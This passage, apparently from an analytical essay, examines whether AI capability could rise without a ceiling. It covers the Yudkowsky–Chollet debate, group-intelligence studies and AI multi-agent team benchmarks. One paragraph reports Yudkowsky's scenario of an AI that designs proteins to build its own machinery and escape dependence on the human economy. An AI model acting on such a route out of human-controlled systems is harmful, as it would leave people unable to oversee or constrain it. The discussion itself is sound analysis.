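Chollet argues that because any intelligence is part of a larger system, its environment limits it. Yudkowsky's standard response is that this is just as true of chimpanzees and mice, yet humans became much smarter than either. The fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't mean that no primate could reach the Moon. He responds the same way to Chollet's claim that smarter parts are harder to coordinate, since that would seem to imply that human brains could not work much better than chimpanzee brains.

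He also disputes what we can learn from children who grow up outside society. A person who sees nothing in childhood doesn't develop normal vision, but it doesn't follow that the ability to see is stored in the environment. Light was reliably present as humans evolved, so there was no selection pressure for a visual system that could develop in the dark. Human company was just as reliably present, so a child's need for it doesn't reveal how much of human intelligence comes from other people, or whether an engineer could build a mind that needs less of it.

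However, a weakness of comparing humans with chimpanzees is that they differ in much more than their brains. A person who flies to the Moon relies on writing, mathematics, metallurgy and a space agency. Hutchins considers it just as likely that new practices, rather than new brains, made modern thought possible, and that biological evolution adapted to those practices afterwards. On that account, much of the gap lies in I and E, and we can learn little from it about what would happen if only c increased.

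But Hutchins also says that human brains differ in important ways from those of every other primate, and he leaves open how much biology and culture each contributed. Chimpanzees that live among people offer a rough way to separate the two, because they have chimpanzee brains but access to many human practices and tools. Some learn to use symbols after extensive language training, but none learns to do engineering. The same surroundings produce very different results with different brains, so component ability matters a great deal, at least across this range.

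A small difference in brains may even have had a very large effect by making culture possible. Hutchins quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who suggests that some slight neural change "lit a kind of intellectual forest fire". If Clark is right, P can rise steeply once c crosses a threshold, because more capable individuals can build up practices that less capable ones could not sustain. This supports the no-ceiling view but provides less evidence about speed, since anatomically modern humans lived for a very long time before anyone invented writing.

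Yudkowsky also cites the fossil record, which shows that brains kept growing over the last few million years of human ancestry. He infers that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns, presumably because mental "software" was improving too. Cultural evolution could explain the same pattern, since a brain that could learn a group's practices would have become more valuable as those practices grew more complex. Under either explanation, the returns to individual ability rose as the surrounding system developed, which counts against the claim that a rich environment leaves little for better brains to do.

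### How much experience an AI needs

Chollet says that a mind needs a body, an upbringing and a particular environment. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but he objects to the step from "some" to "a lot", and from there to "so much that progress must be slow".

His example is a rule for predicting an unfair coin, usually credited to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next flip at

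(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives one half before any flips, and 151/227, or about two thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. Suppose a coin lands heads 73% of the time. A predictor with that number built in is right from the start, but it is wrong for a coin with any other bias. Laplace's rule needs some experience, but not much. It gets close to three quarters within about a dozen flips and close to 73% within a couple of hundred, and it can do the same for other biases.

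Yudkowsky uses the rule against a theorem Chollet cites, that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. That average gives full weight to worlds where the past has no connection to the future. In the actual world, patterns tend to continue, and a general method can exploit them. People function on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the regularities they learned on Earth still hold there.

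The coin example proves that Chollet's inference is invalid. But a coin has only one unknown number, and a few hundred flips take minutes, so the example doesn't show that the experience an AI needs for medicine or AI research is small or quick to obtain.

Go is a better test because human skill at it is a good example of distributed cognition. Players built up that skill over centuries and pass it on through teachers, rivals and records of past games. Yudkowsky doubts that even the most talented person could reinvent all this alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo started with a large store of those records. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any, used a simpler design, and reached a level far above any human after three days of playing against itself.

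AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to any general principle that one agent cannot get much further than civilisation on the same problem. Yudkowsky notes that the chess computer Deep Blue was already one. AlphaGo Zero matters more for distributed cognition because it used none of the inherited knowledge. For this task, a better component replaced a large part of what had been E.

One objection is that Go is unusually well suited to this approach. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, because the rules describe everything that can happen, and every finished game has a definite winner. AlphaGo Zero needed an enormous number of games, but each one took little computation. An AI trying to improve AI research has to run experiments that take time and expensive chips, and it may be hard to tell whether a new model is really better or only better at the tests.

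Yudkowsky anticipated this reply. He saw no "sharp and utter distinction" between Laplace's rule, AlphaGo Zero and a human being, and said that each learns a more general class of problem than the last. He added that human civilisation also taught itself by a kind of self-play, since there were no aliens to teach it. He is right that the difference is one of degree. Computers can check mathematical proofs and test much software, so Go is far from the only subject with quick, reliable feedback. But civilisation's self-play took thousands of years, partly because its experiments could go only as fast as physical events allowed. A field resembles Go to the extent that an AI can find out quickly and reliably when it is wrong.

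AlphaGo Zero was also part of a larger system. It surpassed the human tradition of playing Go, but a team at DeepMind designed it, chose its training method and supplied the chips. Yudkowsky reasonably asks why a machine with a larger and faster brain, specialised for programming, shouldn't get more done on AI than the whole of human civilisation, and Chollet's essay has no good answer. But AlphaGo Zero's success at Go doesn't show that a machine can outperform the organisation that built it.

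### Researchers a thousand times faster

Yudkowsky calls Chollet's statement that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design "startling", and he tests it with a thought experiment in which the minds of AI researchers run 1,000 times faster inside a virtual environment. The researchers have computers but cannot do new physics or biology experiments. Yudkowsky thinks they would clearly develop AI sooner, though progress might be only 50 times faster because they would have to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. He also guesses that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would probably speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most.

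These guesses translate into elasticities. An elasticity here is roughly the percentage by which progress speeds up when an input increases by 1%. (The elasticity of *substitution*, which describes how easily one input can replace another, is a different quantity.) For researcher speed, Yudkowsky's guess gives

ln 50 / ln 1000 ≈ 3.91 / 6.91 ≈ 0.57

so each doubling of researchers' speed would make progress about 1.48 times as fast. For processors the figure is at most ln 5 / ln 1000, or about 0.23. On these numbers researchers' thinking is the more important constraint, contrary to Chollet, but a large bottleneck remains. Progress gets only a twentieth of the speed-up that the researchers do.

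Whether there is also a ceiling depends on what happens beyond the one point Yudkowsky considered. The elasticity might stay at 0.57 however fast the researchers become. Or thinking faster might not shorten some fixed part of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish. If that part takes up 1.9% of the time today, researchers who think 1,000 times as fast would again make progress about 50 times as fast.

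| Researchers' speed | Progress if the elasticity stays at 0.57 | Progress if 1.9% of the work cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 8.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 50 times | 50 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2,500 times | 53 times |

Both columns are consistent with Yudkowsky's guess, but the last column has a ceiling of about 53. If the guess is right, better minds would make some difference, but their contribution could still be limited.

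An elasticity below 1 doesn't by itself prevent an explosion, either. Suppose that AIs do all the research, that better AI simply means faster researchers, and that the first doubling of their speed takes a year. If every doubling is equally hard, the second takes about eight months, because the researchers are now making progress 1.48 times as fast, and the third takes five and a half months. All the doublings would then fit within about three years, unless some other limit intervened. But if each doubling is 48% harder than the one before, every doubling takes a year, and if the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows down. Whether progress speeds up therefore depends on both the elasticity and how quickly research gets harder, and Yudkowsky's thought experiment includes no estimate of the second.

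Yudkowsky argues that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks. The world economy has grown exponentially rather than stalling in 1200 for lack of wheat, so every necessary input must have either kept up or become unnecessary. This is a good argument against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems progress only linearly. But a whole civilisation found those ways around bottlenecks over centuries, so the economy's growth doesn't show how quickly one AI laboratory could do the same. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI able to design proteins to order might build its own biological machinery and stop depending on most of the human economy. The surrounding system would then no longer hold the AI back in the way Chollet describes, but the AI would first have to acquire this ability while it still depended on that system.

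Yudkowsky accepts that growth has physical limits. An expanding intelligence could not travel faster than light, and it would eventually run out of matter and usable energy. But he argues that a limit can be far too high to offer any reassurance, just as a supernova has a finite temperature that nobody could survive. In this debate, "no ceiling" therefore means that distributed cognition gives no reason to expect a limit anywhere near the human level.

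He also said explicitly that he was judging Chollet's arguments, not making the entire case for an intelligence explosion. Most of the reply holds up as a judgement of those arguments, and the examples of chimpanzees and Go both give reason to think that a better component sometimes greatly improves the whole. But the reply offers only the 50-fold figure for AI research itself, and that figure is no better supported by measurement than Chollet's assertion that brains were never the bottleneck.

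## Whether abler people make abler groups

Chollet and Yudkowsky each made an assumption about how closely a system's performance follows the ability of its parts. Psychologists have tried to measure this in small groups of people, usually by testing the members individually and then as a group. In the notation of the first section, they study how P varies with c when the task and the setting stay the same.

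### Steiner's task types

The American psychologist Ivan Steiner argued in 1972 that the answer depends on how a task combines the members' efforts. He distinguished four main types:

- **Additive:** the contributions add up, as when neighbours shovel snow from a road.
- **Disjunctive:** one member's success is enough, as with a riddle whose answer is obvious once somebody finds it.
- **Conjunctive:** everyone has to succeed, or the weakest member sets the level, as with climbers on one rope.
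- **Compensatory:** the group averages its members' judgements, so one person's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

Suppose three people each solve a problem with probability 0.6, independently of one another, and training then raises one of them to 0.9. The table's additive row gives the expected number of successes when each person has a separate problem. The compensatory row uses a majority vote, the closest equivalent to an average when an answer is either right or wrong. The other rows give the group's chance of success, except the weakest-member row, which gives the group's level.

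| Rule | All at 0.6 | One rises to 0.9 | Limit if only that member improves | All at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Disjunctive: one success is enough | 0.936 | 0.984 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Conjunctive: all must succeed | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.36 | 0.729 |
| Conjunctive: the weakest sets the level | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Compensatory: majority vote | 0.648 | 0.792 | 0.84 | 0.972 |

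If one success is enough, the group's success rate rises only from 0.936 to 0.984 because it rarely failed before the training, but its failures drop from 64 in 1,000 to 16. If all must succeed, improving that member alone can never raise the group's success rate above 0.36, the chance that the other two both succeed. If the group does only as well as its weakest member, the training does not improve the group's performance.

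The majority vote gains the most from the training, but the group still reaches only 0.792, well below what the trained member would manage alone, so it would do better to let that person decide. The benefit of an abler member therefore depends partly on whether the group changes how it works, which is the difference between the narrow and wide forms of the question. The conjunctive rules put a low limit on what one better member can do, but the last column shows that most of that limit disappears when everybody improves.

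Steiner also distinguished what a group could achieve from what it does achieve, and called the shortfall process loss. The disjunctive figures assume that a group recognises a right answer when someone offers it, but real groups sometimes talk that person out of it.

Although the arithmetic is certain, it is less certain which of the four types a real task belongs to, and most real tasks probably mix them. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) cite an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of other studies) in which Steiner's typology made little or no difference to how closely members' intelligence tracked group performance. A group's best, worst and average scores also tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which matters. *The role of intelligences in teams*, a review, reports that higher scores on all three are associated with better team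 performance.

### A collective intelligence factor

The best-known evidence that members' intelligence matters little comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists measure general intelligence by using a statistical technique called factor analysis to summarise that tendency in a single score. Woolley's team used the same method to test whether groups show the same pattern.

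In the first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a difficult text. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common.) One factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next for only 18%. A second study of 152 groups, with two to five members each, found almost the same percentages. The two studies involved 699 people.

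Each group then took on a harder task. In the first study this was a game of checkers against a computer, and the group factor predicted the result with a correlation of 0.52. The correlations for the members' average intelligence (0.18) and the most intelligent member's score (0.13) were not statistically significant.

Across both studies, the group factor correlated only 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the highest scorer's. It correlated 0.26 with members' average social sensitivity, measured by a test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower, with a correlation of −0.41 among the groups that wore devices recording who spoke.

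A correlation of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variation, which seems to favour the limit view, but with 192 groups the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.3. Results also differed considerably between tasks. In the first study, the cleverest member's score correlated 0.33 with the group's performance on visual reasoning puzzles and −0.04 with its plan for the shopping trip. Steiner would have expected roughly this, because one person can solve a puzzle for everyone. However, 40 groups are too few to support a firm conclusion about the difference.

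The second study made a more direct comparison by giving the same architectural design task to individuals and groups. Intelligence correlated 0.33 with performance among the 63 people who worked alone, and 0.18 among the groups. Working in a group may have weakened the link, but this difference could easily arise by chance in samples like these.

### Challenges and a larger pool of data

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta came to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2017. They ran three studies in Britain and India with 312 people in 106 groups, and individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. According to Rowe and colleagues, Bates and Gupta found a strong common factor in the groups' scores but attributed it to the members' own intelligence. Neither turn-taking nor the proportion of women predicted group performance. The three samples were small, with 26, 40 and 40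 groups, and the tasks tended to resemble those in ordinary IQ tests, such as filling in missing letters.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, argued that the data did not show that a general factor explains much of how groups perform across a wide range of tasks. They reanalysed six samples from four studies, 487 groups in all, and found that some pairs of tasks had low or even negative correlations. Their simulations showed that much of what the group scores had in common could come from the individuals inside the groups. Credé said in the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) that group dynamics are too complex for one general factor, and that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all matter. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

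If groups have no general factor of ability, the weak link between that factor and members' intelligence is little evidence about any particular task, and Woolley's result is much weaker support for the limit view. This criticism does not show, however, that abler members make better groups.

The defenders then assembled a much larger dataset. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor of a group's score was how its members worked together, followed by individual skill and then group composition. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that group process mattered about twice as much as skill. Although these researchers stress interaction, their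 results give individual skill a good deal more weight than the 2010 paper suggested.

Process and skill are also hard to compare cleanly. In *Assessing collective intelligence in human groups*, Woolley describes the processes as the effort members put in, the strategy they choose, and how well they match the work to each person's skills. An online platform records what the members do while they take the group test. Effort during a test is bound to be a more direct cause of the result than a person's skill is. And giving each job to the person who does it best helps only if somebody does it well. If ability and organisation multiply each other, as in a rule like P = c × I, there is no general answer to which matters more.

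This team's latest analysis, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025), moves somewhat away from the single factor. It used a dataset with the same totals and found strong support for a hierarchical model with three factors, which its subtitle names as collective memory, attention and reasoning.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. Woolley's original battery gave weight to negotiating and coordinating. The later version includes a game in which players each pick a number without talking to each other, and the payoff depends partly on the lowest number picked. Results in that game depend more on trust than on reasoning. Bates and Gupta's tasks, by contrast, rewarded reasoning and vocabulary.

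Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, using only problems with a single correct answer. They studied 105 pairs of Australian students and found a correlation of 0.65 between the members' average intelligence and the pair's collective score. Social sensitivity still helped, but less than intelligence did. Equal turn-taking made no detectable difference, and the pairs that improved most on their members' solo performance talked less equally than the low-scoring pairs, perhaps because the member who knew more took the lead.

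The figure of 0.65 is probably too high. The individual test and one of the three group tests were two halves of the same set of puzzles, and on the other two tests each student answered every question alone before discussing it with the partner. Pairs may also lose less to poor coordination than larger groups do. But the study is good evidence that Woolley's low correlation doesn't hold for every kind of work.

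Another part of the explanation is what researchers count as ability. A general intelligence test measures skill at a particular job only indirectly. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance*, measured the skill directly. They had 1,200 people solve puzzles that involved assigning imaginary students to rooms, respecting each student's preferences and rules about who could live near whom. They then formed 196 groups of three, deliberately including many whose members were all strong or all weak, and gave them new puzzles of the same kind. They had registered their analysis plan in advance.

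Average skill had about three times the effect of social perceptiveness on a group's score, and more than twice the effect of having a mixture of skill levels. When the researchers predicted the scores of groups they had held back from the analysis, average skill was nearly 12 times as important as social perceptiveness. But all the factors they had chosen in advance explained only about 24% of the variation, and their best model, which used more measurements, explained 45%. More skilled groups found better solutions but if anything took longer, so their score per minute showed no clear improvement.

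Including extreme groups can raise the correlation between ability and performance even when ability has the same effect. If researchers put people into groups of three at random, strong and weak members partly cancel out, and the group averages spread only about 58% as widely as the individual scores. Suppose each extra IQ point in a group's average adds one point to its performance, and everything else varies performance with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same as the spread of IQ itself. Random groups of three would then show a correlation of 0.5, while groups whose averages varied as widely as individual scores would show 0.71, although an extra IQ point adds the same amount in both cases. A correlation measures how much of the existing variation between groups comes from ability, but the argument about AI depends on how much performance rises when ability does.

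Small samples make the results noisy. Rowe and colleagues calculated that about 80% of the studies they reviewed had too few groups to reliably detect the sort of correlation researchers in this field expect. In the five samples that allowed a comparison, members' average IQ correlated only 0.06 with performance on a later task (uncertainty range −0.08 to 0.20). Three older meta-analyses of teams in general gave an average correlation of 0.28, about the same as the 0.26 for the collective intelligence factor itself. *Composition considerations for fluid teams*, a more recent review, lists four such meta-analyses, of which three put the correlation at about 0.3 and one found no significant link.

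Results also vary with who ran the study. Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The correlation between members' average IQ and the factor was 0.10 in her team's samples and 0.32 in the independent ones. The laboratories also used different tasks, so nobody can yet say how much of this gap comes from the researchers and how much from the tasks.

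On balance, abler people make abler groups, clearly so when a problem has a right answer and the measured skill is the one the job needs. This supports the no-ceiling view, since improving the members alone usually helps. The limit view is still right on a narrower point, that much of the difference between groups has other causes, at least among people of fairly similar ability.

### Kasparov versus the World

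From June to October 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a single game over the internet against more than 50,000 people. The group had a day to choose each move by vote. Microsoft hosted the match and recruited four young players as analysts, who published recommendations. Kasparov, playing white, won after 62 moves. He said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game.

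Almost any of those 50,000 people would have lost quickly alone. Voting by itself can lift a group well above its average member. Rowe and colleagues describe a study by Kosinski and others that gave people an intelligence test separately and then took the most common answer to each question. The individuals averaged an IQ of 122, and artificial groups of 12 reached the equivalent of 145 without any discussion. Voting works this way when more people choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely for a subtle chess move.

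The World improved on a simple vote by drawing on shared analysis. Irina Krush, one of the four analysts and then 15 years old, collected ideas from a public bulletin board and from other strong players, checked them and published the analysis. The voters followed her recommendations for most of the game. Finding a good move is close to a disjunctive task, because only one person needs to see it, provided the rest can recognise that it is good. Krush and the players around her did most of the recognising. Late in the game, her analysis of one position was not published in time to inform the vote.

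Kasparov's win shows that a huge, loosely structured group does not automatically outperform the best individual, even at a task where numbers ought to help. It shows little more than that, because if the two sides had been equal and half of all such games ended in draws, Kasparov would still have had a one in four chance of winning. He also had the small advantage of moving first, and his opponents discussed their plans where he could read them. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, then the top-rated player, drew a similar game against about 143,000 people on the website Chess.com, in a variant with shuffled starting positions.

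The match also does not measure how much a stronger crowd would have gained, because no one varied the ability of the World's members. The World played best when a few experts did most of the analysis, so the game is at least as good an example of able members improving a group as of a group making up for weak members.

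## Whether stronger models make stronger teams of AI agents

AI agents are language models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a web browser. Researchers who study teams of these agents swap one model for another and keep the instructions, tools and division of labour the same. This comes close to an experiment that psychologists cannot run on human teams, in which much more capable people replace the members and nothing else changes.

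Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether a team scores higher when its members run on a better model, which is the effect of raising component ability c. The second is whether several agents outperform one agent running on the same model, which is the effect of raising n and adding whatever interaction structure I the group needs. The third is whether a more capable model makes a better teammate. The no-ceiling view depends only on the effect of raising c.

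Suppose one agent on an older model solves 40% of a set of tasks and a team of four solves 50%. On a newer model, one agent solves 80% and a team of four solves 75%. Adding agents improved the older model's result and worsened the newer one's, but the newer model's team outperforms the older model's by 25 percentage points.

### Five arrangements of the same models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 configurations. Each combined one model, one arrangement of agents and one of six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and are now more than a year old. The researchers tried five arrangements:

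- A single agent does the whole task. A model that checks its own work still counts as one agent, although some researchers regard the reasoning inside such a model as a small society.
- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent divides up the task and checks what the others hand back.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages with one another in rounds of debate.
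- A hybrid team has a lead agent and also lets the other agents send some messages directly.

Every arrangement had the same tools, task instructions and total computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computation.

Kim and colleagues measured ability with an index that combines tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. Average scores across the six benchmarks rose with the index under all five arrangements. In their statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with a score about 13 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 3 to 22 points. The relation was linear, with no sign that the gains were levelling off or speeding up. They also checked whether ability mattered less in arrangements that needed more steps for each success, and found no such pattern.

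This is encouraging for the no-ceiling view, but not conclusive. The effect of the index falls just short of statistical significance after correction for the 19 effects tested, and six benchmarks could easily be too few to reveal a moderate difference between arrangements. The index is also a rough measure of ability at this kind of work, since it correlates only 0.45 with the models' average scores as single agents on the same benchmarks. The statistical model predicted somewhat better when the researchers measured ability by those scores instead. Almaatouq and colleagues likewise found a strong effect in human groups when they measured skill at the job itself.

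Measures of coordination added little to the predictions. The ability index, the number of tools and the number of agents together accounted for 36% of the variation in scores among configurations held back from the fitting. Adding 16 terms, most of them about coordination, raised this only to 37%. The extra terms were much more useful for choosing an arrangement. The full model picked the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 54% for models that used ability alone.

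### Finance and crafting

The effect of adding agents varied greatly between tasks. The table gives scores averaged over all models, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial research | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
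| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

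Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to learn why finance and crafting differed so much. Asked about a merger, a single agent searched the news, then looked at company filings, and then worked through other material one item at a time without covering enough of it. In a centralised team, one agent studied regulation and news, another studied the filings, and a third studied the effect on the companies' operations, without having to wait for one another's results. The lead agent combined their findings.

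Crafting tasks are hard to divide among agents. In three turns, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did useful work. Each step also depends on the one before, so extra agents cannot shorten the sequence, a limit described by Amdahl's law. The team used much of its budget on messages, which left less for the task.

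Coordination costs are the time, computation and errors that dividing up work adds. A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning per task on average, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns T for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is above 1, doubling the team more than doubles the number of turns. The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, agents in a larger team can therefore do very little thinking per turn. Larger teams need more computing power, but the curve doesn't set an absolute limit on team size, because a laboratory with more computing power could give each agent a larger budget.

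The same study reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed was about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for the teams as for the single agent.

### The 45% line

Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. An agent that already does well leaves a team fewer failures to fix, but the team still needs about as much coordination. The 2026 journal version of the study is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

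An experiment with different team sizes supports the same conclusion. Teams of the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer, and its centralised teams improved little beyond five agents.

The line is only a rough guide. Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on WorkBench, which is above the line, and centralised teams did much worse on Terminal-Bench, which is below it. On the two benchmarks the researchers added later, the rule was right for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark, but those tests used only 20 tasks each.

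The statistical evidence for the line is also weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The paper calls the saturation effect the most robust finding because one coefficient survived both stricter checks. But that coefficient is for the single agent's score, and it is positive, which means that teams did better where single agents did better. The coefficient that would show additional agents helping less as the single agent improves was only suggestive after correction. The better-supported result therefore favours the no-ceiling view.

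Even if the 45% line is exactly right, it only marks when to stop adding agents. A model that has become good enough to work alone has not reached a limit on its own improvement.

### Teams at equal cost

Many reported gains from AI teamwork shrink or disappear when a single model is given as much computing power as the team. A simple way to use that power is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine published studies with this comparison in mind.

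One of them, by Choi and colleagues, shows that whether debate appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a debate among five copies of the model was right 71.5% of the time, against 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a simple vote on the five answers the copies gave before debating. Having five answers raised accuracy, but the debate then reduced the gain.

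Across the studies that allowed both comparisons, 123 team results beat a single answer, but 53 of those did not beat repeated sampling. Teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average is weak evidence about AI teams in general. The finding that weak comparisons make teams look better than they are is more secure, because it holds within individual studies.

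*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The team had a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same small model, and an automated search looked for better instructions for each role. The team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain, but the team made 1.8 times as many calls to the model. The search left the planner and critic with no special instructions, and the critic never changed the executor's decision. Because the model stayed the same throughout, the experiment tests the effect of dividing the labour, not whether a stronger model would make a stronger team.

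*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of ability. It applies Steiner's task types to AI teams, using 13 fairly small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 26% to 85% when they worked alone, and from 29% to 88% when five copies of a model could read one another's answers and revise their own.

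The two sets of figures correlate at about 0.95. As with the human groups, the slope matters more. Each additional point of accuracy a model scored alone went with about 0.9 additional points for its team. Without the two strongest models, the slope is about 1.2. So on these tasks, improving the model's accuracy improved the team's by roughly the same amount. This is partly because all five members improved together and one agent could in principle answer each question without help, neither of which is true of engineering a large system.

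Adding copies did far less. On a set of school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one agent was right rose from 34% for one agent to 54% for thirty, so larger teams found more correct answers. But voting recovered almost none of this gain, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula gives the number of truly independent agents that would be worth as much as N agents whose results have a correlation of ρ:

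effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average correlation in these experiments was 0.78, which makes thirty copies equivalent to about 1.3 independent agents. Adding more copies can't raise this above 1/0.78, which also rounds to 1.3. Letting agents revise their answers helped a great deal, but having one colleague helped as much as having 29. Much of that gain probably came from the chance to think again, since agents had to answer in the first round before doing any reasoning.

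Estimation, a compensatory task in Steiner's terms, shows the problem even more clearly. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked models for rough estimates of quantities. Averaging the answers from copies of one model removed only about 6% of the error, because the copies erred in the same direction on each question. Even a million copies would therefore do barely better than one on a question that the model gets consistently wrong.

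### Which member to improve

In the cases so far, every member of the team improved at once. An organisation may instead have one excellent model and several mediocre ones, and then it matters where in the team it puts the excellent one.

Kim and colleagues tested centralised teams that searched the web. In all three model families, teams with a weak leader and strong workers did better than teams with a strong leader and weak workers. A likely reason is that a leader can combine only what the workers find. With Anthropic's models, teams with a weak leader and strong workers scored 42%, compared with 32% when every member was strong. In the other two families, mixing strengths lowered the score. All these results come from one benchmark, so they do not establish that a good leader matters less than good workers in general. A software project, for example, might suffer more from a bad plan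 than from one slow programmer.

Voting can waste a strong member's ability. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined the answers of five models and, in effect, looked for the best possible team. The teams they selected scored 83.2%, above their members' average of 61.0% but below the 86.8% that the strongest member scored alone. As in the earlier example of three people who solve problems by majority vote, the team would have done better to follow its strongest member.

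On the estimation task, by contrast, a mixed team of five small models was more accurate than any of its members, because different models tend to err in different directions. A less able model can therefore still be useful if its mistakes differ enough from the others'. Variety has some value apart from the members' ability, but improving the members can still be useful.

### Ability and teamwork

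A stronger model might know more and still work poorly with others. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested this with 18 models and 240 tasks taken from accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations. The tasks cover eight parts of teamwork, including sharing information, reporting misconduct, handling conflict and noticing work that nobody has taken on.

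Wu and colleagues tested each model on three versions of every task. The model first worked alone with all the facts, then in a small team where everyone behaved well, and finally in a team where one member followed a script to cause trouble. The other teammates ran on the same models throughout. The researchers scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone, so that a low score would reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of knowledge.

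Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with extra reasoning time, had the best score, 82.2 out of 100. At their default settings, the models scored between 19.1 and 76.6. Every model lost between 20 and 47 points when the troublesome teammate replaced the well-behaved one.

Among the 17 models scored on a public index of general ability, the index score correlates 0.92 with the teamwork score and accounts for 85% of its variation. The teamwork scoring already leaves out tasks that a model can't do alone, so this is strong evidence that more capable models usually make better teammates too. Models of similar ability still sometimes differed widely. Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 are within one point of each other on the index, yet Gemini scored 11 points higher as a teammate. The researchers stress such differences and give the overall correlation in an appendix.

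However, the correlation depends heavily on the weaker models. Among the six models that score above 50 on the ability index, it is about −0.5. Six models are too few to show that more ability makes teamwork worse, but there is no sign that the strong correlation continues at the top of the range. Extra reasoning time, without any change to the model itself, raised the scores of five out of six models by only 3 to 6 points and lowered the score of the sixth.

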